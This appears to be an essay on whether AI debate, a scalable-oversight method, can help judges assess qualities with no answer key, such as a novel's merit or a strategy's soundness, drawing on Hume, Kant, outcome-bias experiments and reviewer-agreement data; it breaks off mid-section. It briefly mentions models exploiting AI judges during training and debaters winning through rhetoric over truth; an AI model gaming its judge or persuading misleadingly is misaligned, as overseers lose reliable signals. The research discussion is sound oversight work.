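# Debating qualities that have no objective test, such as literary merit and strategic soundness

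## How AI debate works and where it relies on a known answer

AI debate is a method for judging answers that a person would struggle to judge alone. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, reads the argument and decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way for people to supervise systems that know more, or reason better, than they do. Researchers call that problem scalable oversight.

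Most tests of debate have used questions whose answers the experimenters already knew, such as what happens in a story, whether a piece of code works, or which suspect committed a crime. Many of the judgments people want help with, such as whether a novel is good or a company's strategy is sound, have no known answer to check against.

### The procedure and its premise

In the game Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said "the most useful true thing". One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate, having learned to give answers that would survive an opponent's challenges.

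In the original game, the debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one, but most later experiments assign them opposite sides. Some also have both debaters write at the same time, so that neither gains from going last.

Irving and colleagues base their case that debate favors the truth on one premise, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a story consistent with whatever the opponent may bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the premise holds, they hope, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They treat the premise as an empirical matter that could hold in one setting and fail in another. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt it in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, which found that rhetorical tricks shifted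 people's verdicts on detective stories by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them.

The 2018 paper also has an example from arithmetic that shows the method at its best. The question is how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, and there are too many for any judge to count. Alice, the first debater, states a total for the whole range and another for its lower half. If her overall total is false, her figure for at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob, her opponent, points to that half. She divides it again, he again picks the false part, and they continue until they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge can then settle the original question with some addition and subtraction and by checking whether that one number is prime.

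The general version comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The judge can run a quick check, H, that returns yes or no. Alone, the judge can only compute H(q) for a question q. If an adviser adds evidence x, the answer is yes if some x makes H(q, x) return yes. If an opponent then adds a reply y, the answer is yes only if some x makes H(q, x, y) return yes for every y. Each further round adds another "some" or "every". If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way.

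Irving and colleagues call this no more than an analogy, but it shows that the result depends on H, a final check that the judge gets right, however many rounds the debate has. Theorists have kept this assumption even for messier problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) design rules for arguing about claims that involve "fuzzy human judgment", such as whether a piece of social science is sound. Their mathematics, like all the earlier theory they survey, treats human judgment as an oracle, which takes a question and returns a yes or a no.

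### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question of taste, "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice proposes Alaska. Bob takes the lead by proposing Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that "Bali is out since your passport won't arrive in time", a flaw the judge had not thought of. Bob answers that "Expedited passport service only takes two weeks." They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind.

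The proposal therefore included questions of preference from the start. But in the holiday example, the two debaters argue about passports, and the judge can look up how long a passport takes. They never argue about the preference for warm places. The judge is the person going on the holiday and already has that preference. Irving and colleagues assume this when they suppose a judge who can rank any two destinations before the debate.

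A follow-up essay, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), repeats the example and adds an exchange. One debater objects that Bali is far too hot, and the other replies that the judge would rather be too hot than too cold. Taste enters the argument only as another fact about the judge, which the judge can confirm immediately. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described the judge following the steps of a debate down to "some ground fact" that the judge can look up or check. In the holiday debate, some of these facts are about flights and others are about the traveller.

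The 2018 paper does allow for a debate that cannot get there. Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are "too dissimilar to compare". To beat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. If he cannot, the honest result is that the question has no confident answer. (Moral questions, where the judge may start out with the wrong sentiments, they left to future experiments.)

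Judging whether a novel is good is harder in one respect than judging where someone should go on holiday. The traveller's own preference settles the choice of holiday, but a reader can like a novel without it being good, and other readers are entitled to disagree about its merit.

### How experiments keep score

To test whether debate helps, experimenters usually compare it with consultancy, in which one adviser argues one side without an opponent and the judge can normally ask questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) established this condition. Experimenters assign the adviser the right answer to defend half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%.

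The score is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's choice matches the ground truth, an answer fixed independently of the judges. The best-known figures come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters were copies of what was then a leading language model, and they could read a science-fiction story several thousand words long that the judge could not. The judge saw a question about the story, two possible answers, and three rounds of argument, with up to 150 words per debater in each round. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text so the judge knew which to trust.

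| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also measured persuasiveness, which is how often a debater convinces the judge, regardless of which side is correct. When they selected arguments for persuasiveness, AI judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. They present this encouraging result for debate as evidence that the method could work where no ground truth exists. But while persuasiveness can be measured by counting wins, they needed an answer key to find that selecting for it made debate verdicts more accurate. Without a key, they could still have selected arguments the same way, but nobody would know whether this had made the verdicts better or worse.

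The answer key was also unusually clean, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it removes every question on which careful readers differ. Their annotators spent over a thousand hours on arguments about works of fiction, and no one asked whether a story was good.

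Later experiments suggest that much of debate's advantage came from the story being hidden from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task, though they concede that consultancy is probably easy to beat because half the consultants argue for a wrong answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information, debate helped a little or not at all.

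Elasky and Nakasako got a worse result on coding problems and visual puzzles, where they let the debaters choose their own answers and showed those answers to the judge. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge only the proposed answers, without any arguments, worked as well or better. Debate did the most damage when both debaters were wrong. In those cases, on one set of coding problems, the judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Their explanation is that a judge who watches two confident parties rebut each other tends to conclude that one of them must be right.

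*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a second study by the same pair with a third researcher, reports more favourable results and a possible reason for the difference. One model proposed a solution, and another critiqued it and could agree or disagree. Debate led to better verdicts from the judge than consultancy did in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them.

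These results bear most closely on questions of quality, because a judge of a novel can read the novel and a board weighing a strategy can read the strategy document. Khan and colleagues' gains depended on the debaters having a text that the judge lacked, so they are a poor guide to what debate would do in either case. In the full-information cases where debate did help, the judge had something to check, such as an input on which the code fails.

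The newest work still scores debates against known answers. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology by hand, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Researchers use known answers because, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out, debate is meant for cases where there is no other source of truth, but in those cases no one can measure whether it has worked.

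### Qualities that belong to a whole

Here, a holistic quality is a property of a whole work or plan that cannot be determined from any single part or checklist. Literary merit and strategic soundness are examples.

Two readers may disagree about a long family novel in which almost nothing happens for a hundred pages in the middle. One finds those pages slack, while the other thinks the ending would have no force without them. Both can cite the same chapter. A checklist would not settle the matter either, since a book can earn good marks for plot, characters and sentences and still be lifeless.

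Or suppose a maker of kitchen appliances plans to close its shops, sell only online, and use the saved rent to fund a cheaper range. A judge can check the rent, the sales figures and rivals' prices. Each step might be feasible, but together they might still leave the firm in a price war with much larger companies. Whether the plan is sound depends on how the steps fit together, how rivals respond, and how much risk the owners can tolerate.

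The halving that worked for prime numbers has no obvious counterpart for literary merit. A novel's merit is not the sum of the merits of its two halves, and a debater who calls the book good is not committed to any claim about the quality of a particular chapter. Irving and colleagues recognized the general problem that a debate follows one line of argument, while many judgments require weighing several together. They thought debate would work if the considerations combined in a way as simple as addition, but said it was unclear whether it would work otherwise.

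The lack of an objective test matters in practice because developers want to train AI systems to write better stories, research proposals and business plans. A program can't grade these the way it can grade code or a proof. Elasky and colleagues point out that training for creative writing and experimental design relies on ratings from human experts or other AI models. Expert ratings are slow and expensive, and a model in training can learn to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses. Debate is one candidate for a better training signal, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives some early evidence for it.

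*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and answers that experts reliably agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and may leave reasonable experts in disagreement. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise because people recognise a good result when they see one. Others are hard to supervise because people make systematic errors in judging them. The paper's examples of these harder tasks include deciding which lines of research deserve support, and judging a company's strategy seems to belong in the same category.

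However, they count writing as easy to supervise because they think people can give a reliable training signal for it. This is surely right for a clear email or a tidy summary, but it is much less obvious for a novel. A reader's first approval may not last, and when two good critics disagree, it is far from clear that either is wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest running experiments on tasks that are easy for an expert and hard for everyone else, and treating the expert's verdict as the ground truth. This is a reasonable workaround as long as the experts agree. But suppose two experienced editors read the family novel, and one would publish it while the other would reject it. If a judge sides with one editor before a debate and the other afterward, the judge has not become more accurate by any measure available in these experiments. The judge may have understood for the first time what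 the slow chapters are for, or may just have been swayed by a more persuasive debater. Without an answer key, it is unclear what it would mean for debate to help.

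## What it can mean for a judgment of quality to be right

People say there are "no objective criteria" for judging novels or plans. The phrase can describe four different situations, and a debate could achieve different things in each.

In some cases, there is a truth but the judge cannot see it. A company may have a large debt that its published summary leaves out, and a judge who has only the summary will not know about it. Khan and colleagues created this situation on purpose by hiding the story from their judges.

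In other cases, the outcome is known later, but luck makes it hard to tell whether the judgment was right. If a bakery opens a second shop, in three years the shop will have made money or closed, but roadworks outside the door may have had as much to do with that as the decision to open it.

Sometimes a judgment is right if qualified judges would agree on it. Listeners who have heard hundreds of performances may agree about whether a violinist's phrasing is graceful, even though no device measures this, and someone who has heard two has reason to defer to them.

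And sometimes there is no fact at all, as when one person prefers sweet wine and another dry.

Where a novel or a strategy belongs depends on what one takes merit or soundness to be.

| Situation | A novel belongs here if | A strategy belongs here if |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden truth | merit is a property of the text that readers can miss, such as how well its parts serve its purpose | soundness depends on the real odds and stakes, which the judge knows only in part |
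| Late, noisy truth | merit is whatever earns lasting admiration | a sound plan is one that works |
| Qualified agreement | merit is what good critics would jointly approve | soundness is what experienced strategists would endorse, given the same information |
| No fact | each reader's response is right for that reader | the dispute is about which goals or risks the owners should want |

A plan usually involves several of these. For the appliance maker, the rent is a fact, the rivals' response will be known only later, and how much risk to take may be for the owners alone to decide.

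### Hume's true judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic argument for a standard of agreement in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757).

1. Beauty is a feeling in the person who reads or looks, and not a quality in the thing itself. A feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so it cannot be false in the way a belief can.
2. Even so, nobody takes seriously a reader who puts the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton. Hume compares this to saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.
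3. Some works please people across countries and centuries. Homer pleased Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased Paris and London.
4. Human nature must therefore be such that certain qualities tend to please. When they fail to please someone, the usual cause is a defect in that person or an unfavourable situation, just as a fever spoils the sense of taste.
5. Few people are free of such defects. Those who are make "true judges", and their joint verdict is the standard.

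Hume gives five marks of a true judge. Strong sense lets a critic see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose. Delicacy is the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. Practice includes reading the same work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and confused. Comparison matters because someone who has met only crude ballads will admire them. The last is freedom from prejudice, which requires a critic to forget any friendship or quarrel with the author and to take the point of view of the audience the author wrote for.

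Hume does not expect true judges to agree about everything. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks it pointless to ask which age is right. He calls differences that come from temperament or the customs of one's country "blameless on both sides". Scholars disagree about how much true judges can differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hume's Aesthetics*, some take them to be ideal critics who never differ, and others take them to be real people with preferences they cannot shed. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the judges' joint verdict is the standard because it includes their blameless differences, not because their verdicts converge.

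Hume would therefore ask whether either of the two editors who disagree about the family novel has read it only once, fallen out with the author, or never read another long book of the kind. If so, there is a reason to trust the other editor more. If not, the disagreement may be blameless, and a debate that moved a judge from one side to the other would not have corrected a mistake.

### Is the argument circular?

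Critics of the essay have long complained that its definition of good art is circular. Windsor recounts in *Not Circular* (2023) that the philosopher Peter Kivy gave the complaint its standard form: good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and people with the five marks are those who approve good works.

Kivy thought that Hume could mostly avoid circularity. Good sense and freedom from prejudice show in how a person reasons about anything, so we can recognise them without first knowing which novels are good. To identify delicacy, he suggested looking at how sensitive a person is to events in life generally. Windsor reasonably doubts this, since many people who are easily moved by life miss what is going on in a poem.

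Jeffrey Wieand replies that the verdicts of true judges might settle what is beautiful even if we could not tell who those judges were. Windsor answers that such a standard would be useless in practice and that we would have no reason to believe in it. James Noxon accepted the circle as a description of history. Works survive because devoted people preserve them, and those people earn their reputations by appreciating such works. This may well be what happens, but it does not justify preferring one person's taste to another's.

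Windsor's own solution is the test of time. If long and widespread admiration identifies good works, we can find them without first deciding who the good critics are. We can then draw general rules from those works and test critics by whether they notice the same qualities when a new work contains them in small amounts.

This seems the best of the replies, though it relies heavily on posterity. Windsor concedes that Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. Posterity can also admire only the books that someone kept in print, so Noxon's devoted preservers may have had more influence than Windsor allows. And the test has not happened yet for a novel that came out last month. An experimenter could use old books to choose the judges, and then ask those judges about the new one.

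One can still ask why these five marks should count. Kivy pointed out that calling someone's sense "good" already expresses approval, so an argument about beauty may just become an argument about who has good sense. Hume answers that whether a particular person has the marks is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other, and that everyone values the marks. The claim that everyone values them is too strong. Windsor mentions two cases that count against it. The art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without first studying them at length, and people may appreciate some kinds of dance music best when drunk.

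### The key in the cask

To explain delicacy, Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine reputed to be excellent. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. The onlookers laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

Each kinsman has noticed one half of the same object, though they seem to contradict each other until the key is found. So expert disagreement does not always mean that there is nothing to be right about. But the key proves only that there was leather and iron in the wine. It does not prove that they made the wine worse, or that the wine was good to begin with, which everyone in the story already believed. As Windsor notes, nothing in the story connects the taste of iron with the quality of the wine. Hume's general rules of art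 have to supply that connection.

A debater who knows there is an iron key in the cask is in a strong position, because the judge can check that claim, much as a judge can check whether a number is prime. Novels also contain details that a judge can check. A character may know a secret that nobody has told her, or a chapter may repeat an earlier one almost word for word. Windsor gives an example from painting. In Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, one disciple's outstretched arms recede into the picture, and the farther hand is too large. One debater can point to the hand, and the judge can measure it. The other debater would do best to admit the error and deny that it matters. Odd proportions may be a fault in an Italian baroque painting but not in a cubist one, and Windsor himself says that finding the error does little to establish how good the picture is overall.

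Hume describes another way to argue with a bad critic when there is nothing to measure. The arguer states a principle, shows it at work in examples whose effect the critic already feels, and then shows that it applies to the case in dispute. A debater could use the same steps on a judge. To argue that the slow middle of the family novel is a weakness, she might propose that a long delay should change what the reader hopes or fears, find such a delay in a novel the judge loves, and then argue that these hundred pages change nothing. Her opponent might name another novel the judge loves that breaks the principle. Both debaters would then be using the judge's own past responses as evidence.

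Sometimes there is neither physical evidence, like the key in Hume's story, nor a principle that the judge accepts. Hume insists that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, although it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. The judge of a debate is in the bystanders' position, and the debater can only tell the judge to look again for a particular flaw. This can be honest, and Hume observes that many people enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. But a person told to look for a flaw may find it in any work, and a debater whose job is to attack the work has a reason to mention the flaw whether or not he noticed it himself. The kinsmen's reports were impressive because they named leather and iron before anyone had seen the key.

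### Kant on quarrelling without proof

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), explains how an argument about taste could be worth having even if neither side can ever prove its case. He thinks we can quarrel about taste but cannot dispute about it. In both cases people hope to reach agreement, but only disputing relies on proof from definite concepts.

This leads to what Kant calls an antinomy, a pair of claims that each seem true and seem to contradict each other. The thesis is that a judgment of taste does not rest on concepts, since otherwise we could prove it. The antithesis is that it does rest on concepts, since otherwise we could not even quarrel, having no basis for claiming that others ought to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that Kant thinks someone who calls a thing beautiful does claim that others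 ought to agree, even though the judgment comes from a feeling of pleasure. Someone who says "I like this wine" also speaks from a feeling of pleasure but makes no such claim.

His solution is that "concept" means something different in each claim. The thesis rules out a definite concept, one with conditions we could check, while the antithesis requires only an indefinite one, from which nothing can be proved. He identifies this indefinite concept with the idea of the "supersensible", something beyond all possible experience that underlies both the object and the people judging it, and he admits that he cannot make this clearer. Many readers may not accept this last step, but his description of how people talk is convincing without it. A reader who calls a novel good seems to mean more than "I enjoyed it", and cannot derive the verdict from a definition of a good novel.

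If Kant is right, a debate about a book's literary merit cannot be settled by checking, as the debate about prime numbers can. It ends, if it ever does, when someone comes to see the book differently. A survey of readers would not settle it either. Kant says that a judgment of taste claims to be valid for everyone, but that this validity does not rest on collecting votes. Votes would show how many people agree but not whether they ought to.

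Relativists reply that nobody is obliged to agree with a judgment of quality. Kant describes this position in order to reject it. On this view, the demand for everyone's assent is an illusion, and we call a verdict correct only because many people happen to share it, their senses being alike. Relativists can explain why people still quarrel, since people like others to share their enthusiasms and sometimes a prize or a publishing contract depends on the result. They can also say that argument changes minds by drawing attention to features that a person turns out to enjoy. The comparison of Ogilby with Milton is harder for them, because they have to say that a reader who prefers Ogilby is unusual but not mistaken, though some people will accept that. Watching debates would not settle whether Kant or the relativist is right, since both can expect people to quarrel and sometimes to end up agreeing.

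### Good bets that lose

A sound plan can fail, so judging a strategy is harder than checking whether it succeeded. Suppose the appliance maker's plan has a 60% chance of gaining £50 million and a 40% chance of losing £30 million. On average it gains £18 million, so a firm that can survive the loss has a good reason to go ahead, even though the plan may fail.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome once they know the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from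 it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

In later experiments, Baron and Hershey told a new group that the physician knew no more than they did and that someone else would operate. The effect remained, so it could not be explained by suspicions that the physician had extra knowledge or had bungled the surgery. It also appeared when people rated choices about simple gambles from −30 to 30. A man's choice to turn down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings also depended on outcomes that never happened. If he took the $200, his choice was rated 15.1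 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300.

The final experiment is the most striking because the better decision-maker lost. In it, 111 students in a class on decision-making imagined a classmate drawing cards for both of them, where each would get $20 for a red card. The classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one. Yet of the students who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. Of those who read that the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

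These samples were small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who thought it should not were also biased by it.

It is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the decision-maker knew things the judge does not. A board that hears only that a plan failed therefore has reason to suspect the plan was unsound, but it would be a mistake to keep counting the outcome after learning everything the planners knew. Some of the experiments also suggest that knowing the outcome changes how much weight people give to the arguments on each side.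 Anyone using a debate to test whether a plan was sound should therefore hold the debate before the result is known, or keep the result from the judge.

### Four ways to measure whether debate helps

When there is a hidden truth, "debate helps" can mean that judges become more accurate. This is the usual and cleanest measure, but it covers only what someone can eventually check. For example, a judge could correctly say which casks of wine have a key in them and still have no idea which wine is better.

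If later outcomes show whether a judgment of quality was right, debate would help if it made judges better at predicting those outcomes. The judge could give a probability of success instead of a yes or no, so that a failure after a forecast of 60% would not simply count as an error. Outcomes also depend on luck, so an experiment would need many cases. Suppose that sound plans succeed 60% of the time and unsound ones 40%. Even an experimenter who had already sorted the plans perfectly would need nearly a hundred of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No debate will sort them perfectly, so a real experiment would need more. Firms also rarely carry out the plans they reject, so nobody learns how those would have done. For novels, the equivalent is predicting lasting admiration, which could take a century to check.

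If the standard is what qualified judges would agree on, the natural measure is held-out agreement, meaning how often the judge's verdict matches that of experts who have not seen the debate. Experts who had seen it might have been swayed by the same clever argument. The measure works well when experts mostly agree, and how often they do is an empirical question. Suppose six in ten good critics admire a novel. A judge who sides with the other four matches a randomly chosen critic only 40% of the time, though Hume might call that judge's view blameless. It would be fairer to ask the judge what share of good critics would admire the book. Even this would not expose a prejudice that all the critics share. A judge who recognized Caravaggio's merit in 1800, when he was out of favor, would have scored badly.

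If there is no fact about quality, debate can at most help judges reach a verdict they keep after reflection. An experimenter could measure this by asking for the verdict again a month later, after a second reading. Hume gives a reason to wait, which is that a florid kind of beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. But people also stick to their verdicts out of pride, or because they remember what they said last time, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did. A judge with a fixed dislike of long novels would score perfectly on this measure by keeping the same verdict for decades. The measure is more useful if, before answering again, the judge hears new debaters make the strongest case against the first verdict.

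## How far expert critics and AI judges disagree

The usefulness of held-out agreement depends on how often experts agree with each other. Researchers have measured expert agreement on short stories, films, wine, research proposals and mental health advice, but their results are hard to compare directly because they used different measures.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high by chance alone. If two editors each reject 90% of manuscripts, choosing independently and at random, they will on average both reject 81% and both accept 1%, and so agree on 82%.

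Kappa is a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for the dice-rolling editors and 1 for two editors who never differ. If the editors read the manuscripts, each still rejected 90%, and they agreed on 91%, kappa would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Researchers conventionally call values between about 0.4 and 0.6 moderate agreement.

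When judges give scores instead of verdicts, researchers usually report a reliability coefficient, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the works. A reliability of 0.25 means that a quarter of the variation does, and the rest comes from other sources, such as who the judges were and what mood they were in. Many researchers treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. Reliability also depends on how much the works vary in quality. If ten novels are almost equally good, reliability will be low even when the judges' scores never differ by more than a point.

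Averaging over judges raises reliability. If one judge has reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), so nine judges with 0.25 each reach 0.75 together. A panel can therefore be reliable even when its members agree only weakly with each other. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, note that reported reliabilities are often 0.7 to 0.9 for panels of experts who rate creative work independently. These panels average about ten judges, and ten judges can reach 0.8 with an individual reliability of only 0.29.

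### From agreement to accuracy

If there is a right answer, the rate at which two critics agree gives a rough idea of how often each is right.

1. Suppose every novel is either good or not, and each critic gives the right verdict with probability a, independently of the other.
2. Both are right with probability a², and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)². With only two possible verdicts, two critics who are both wrong also agree.
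3. They therefore agree with probability A = a² + (1 − a)².
4. Rearranging gives 2A − 1 = (2a − 1)².
5. If the critics do better than a coin, a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2.

Critics can have fairly good judgment even when their agreement is modest. Suppose two critics give each novel a yes-or-no verdict and make errors independently. If each is right about 80% of the novels, they will agree on only 68%, because both will be right about 64% and both wrong about 4%. Critics who agree on 53%, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance, could still each be right about 62% of the time.

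The calculation assumes, without testing, that there is one right answer and that both critics are trying to find it. Two people saying whether they like each wine in a series will also agree some percentage of the time, and the formula will convert that percentage into an "accuracy" even if there is no right answer.

The other assumptions can fail too. Two critics taught by the same teacher to despise science fiction will agree about it, whatever the merits of the books. A critic who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 70% of the time also agree on 68% of cases, so the formula's estimate of 80% may describe neither of them. The formula also assumes that critics are as good at recognising good books as bad ones, so it would rate the dice-rolling editors, who agree on 82% of manuscripts, as 90% accurate. Agreement of 68% also fits two critics who are each wrong 80% of the time.

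### Stories, films and poems

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, asked eight writers and teachers of writing how they judge short fiction, and turned the answers into the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. It has 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the fictional world is believable to the senses. Ten other experts, including lecturers and literary agents, then applied the tests to 48 stories, and three experts read each story.

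Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.41. It was lowest, at 0.27, on whether a story was coherent and whether it balanced scenes with summary. It was highest, at 0.66, on originality of theme and rhetorical complexity. This is surprising, since coherence seems more like a matter of fact than originality does.

The experts agreed more on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69 between their totals. Adding up 14 answers evens out some of the noise in each, but the choice of stories probably helped too. Twelve came from the *New Yorker* and passed 85% of the tests, while the other 36 came from AI models of 2023 and passed between 9% and 30%, depending on the model. Any two experts who could see this gap would tend to agree. They might agree much less about which of two *New Yorker* stories was better, which is closer to the dispute between the two editors of the family novel.

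Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, recommend measuring particular attributes of a story instead of its overall quality. Doing so may make a verdict easier to explain, but the low figure for coherence suggests that experts may not agree more about individual attributes than about overall quality.

Film critics agree about as much as the fiction experts do. In *Evaluating Agreement and Disagreement Among Movie Reviewers* (1997), Alan Agresti and Larry Winner compared reviews of 160 films by the American television critics Gene Siskel and Roger Ebert, classing each review as favourable, mixed or unfavourable. The two critics agreed on 63% of the films, with a kappa of 0.39. On 23 films, one review was favourable and the other unfavourable.

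With poems, the sharpest disagreement was between groups of judges. In 2015, Carolyn Lamb, Daniel Brown and Charles Clarke collected 90 poems. A third came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, and a third from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem. The rest were poems that had received no praise on a beginners' web forum. The researchers asked people without expertise to rate the collection. Sawicki and colleagues report that the quality ratings correlated negatively with the prestige of the venue (−0.33), with poems from the forum tending to rate highest and poems from *Poetry* lowest.

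Sawicki and colleagues call the place of publication the ground truth, but it reflects only what editors chose. Untrained readers may miss what is good in the *Poetry* poems, as Hume would expect, or editors and the public may want different things from a poem. In either case, an experimenter measuring held-out agreement would first have to decide whose agreement counts, because a debate that moved a judge toward the editors' view could be a success measured against the editors and a failure measured against the public.

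### Research plans and papers

A research proposal is a plan, so grant reviews offer some evidence about how people judge strategy. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Reviewers scored the applications from 1 to 7. After excluding incomplete and unsuitable records, the researchers calculated the reliability of the scores for each funder.

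| Funder | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average score | Reviewers needed to reach 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

These funders average three to five reviewers per application. Their figures resemble those in Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, which reviewed 105 papers. Most single-reviewer reliabilities it cites are near 0.2, including 0.19 for the sciences and 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, though one study's was 0.80.

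Reliability can be low even when reviewers disagree only slightly. Foundation Dam has the lowest reliability in the table, but its reviewers also differed least, typically by about half a point from an application's average score. Its applications received similar scores, so even small differences between reviewers could change how the applications ranked. The same could happen with a publisher's shortlist or a board's last few options, where the weak candidates are already gone.

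Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that removing all differences in how harsh or lenient reviewers are would cut disagreement by only about 1.5%, so a funder would gain little by adjusting scores for them. Most of the disagreement was specific to a particular reviewer reading a particular application. The researchers had also predicted that hand-picked specialists would agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. The specialists may have received harder applications or known more about what could go wrong.

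NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%) in 2014 and on 23% of 882 papers in 2021. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. If they had accepted about the same share at random, they would have disagreed on roughly 35%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only about 0.26 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021. The 2021 organisers concluded that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its review.

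Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, followed up the papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the process identified poor papers well but good papers badly. Guthrie and colleagues cite a similar view, that grant panels can pick out the top 20–30% of applications but not the top 10%. This suggests that a judge's verdict that a plan is bad will be easier to check against experts than a verdict that it is the best of several good ones.

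### The same judge twice

Two critics may disagree because they have different standards, or because at least one of them would have said something else on another day. Asking each critic only once cannot separate the two explanations.

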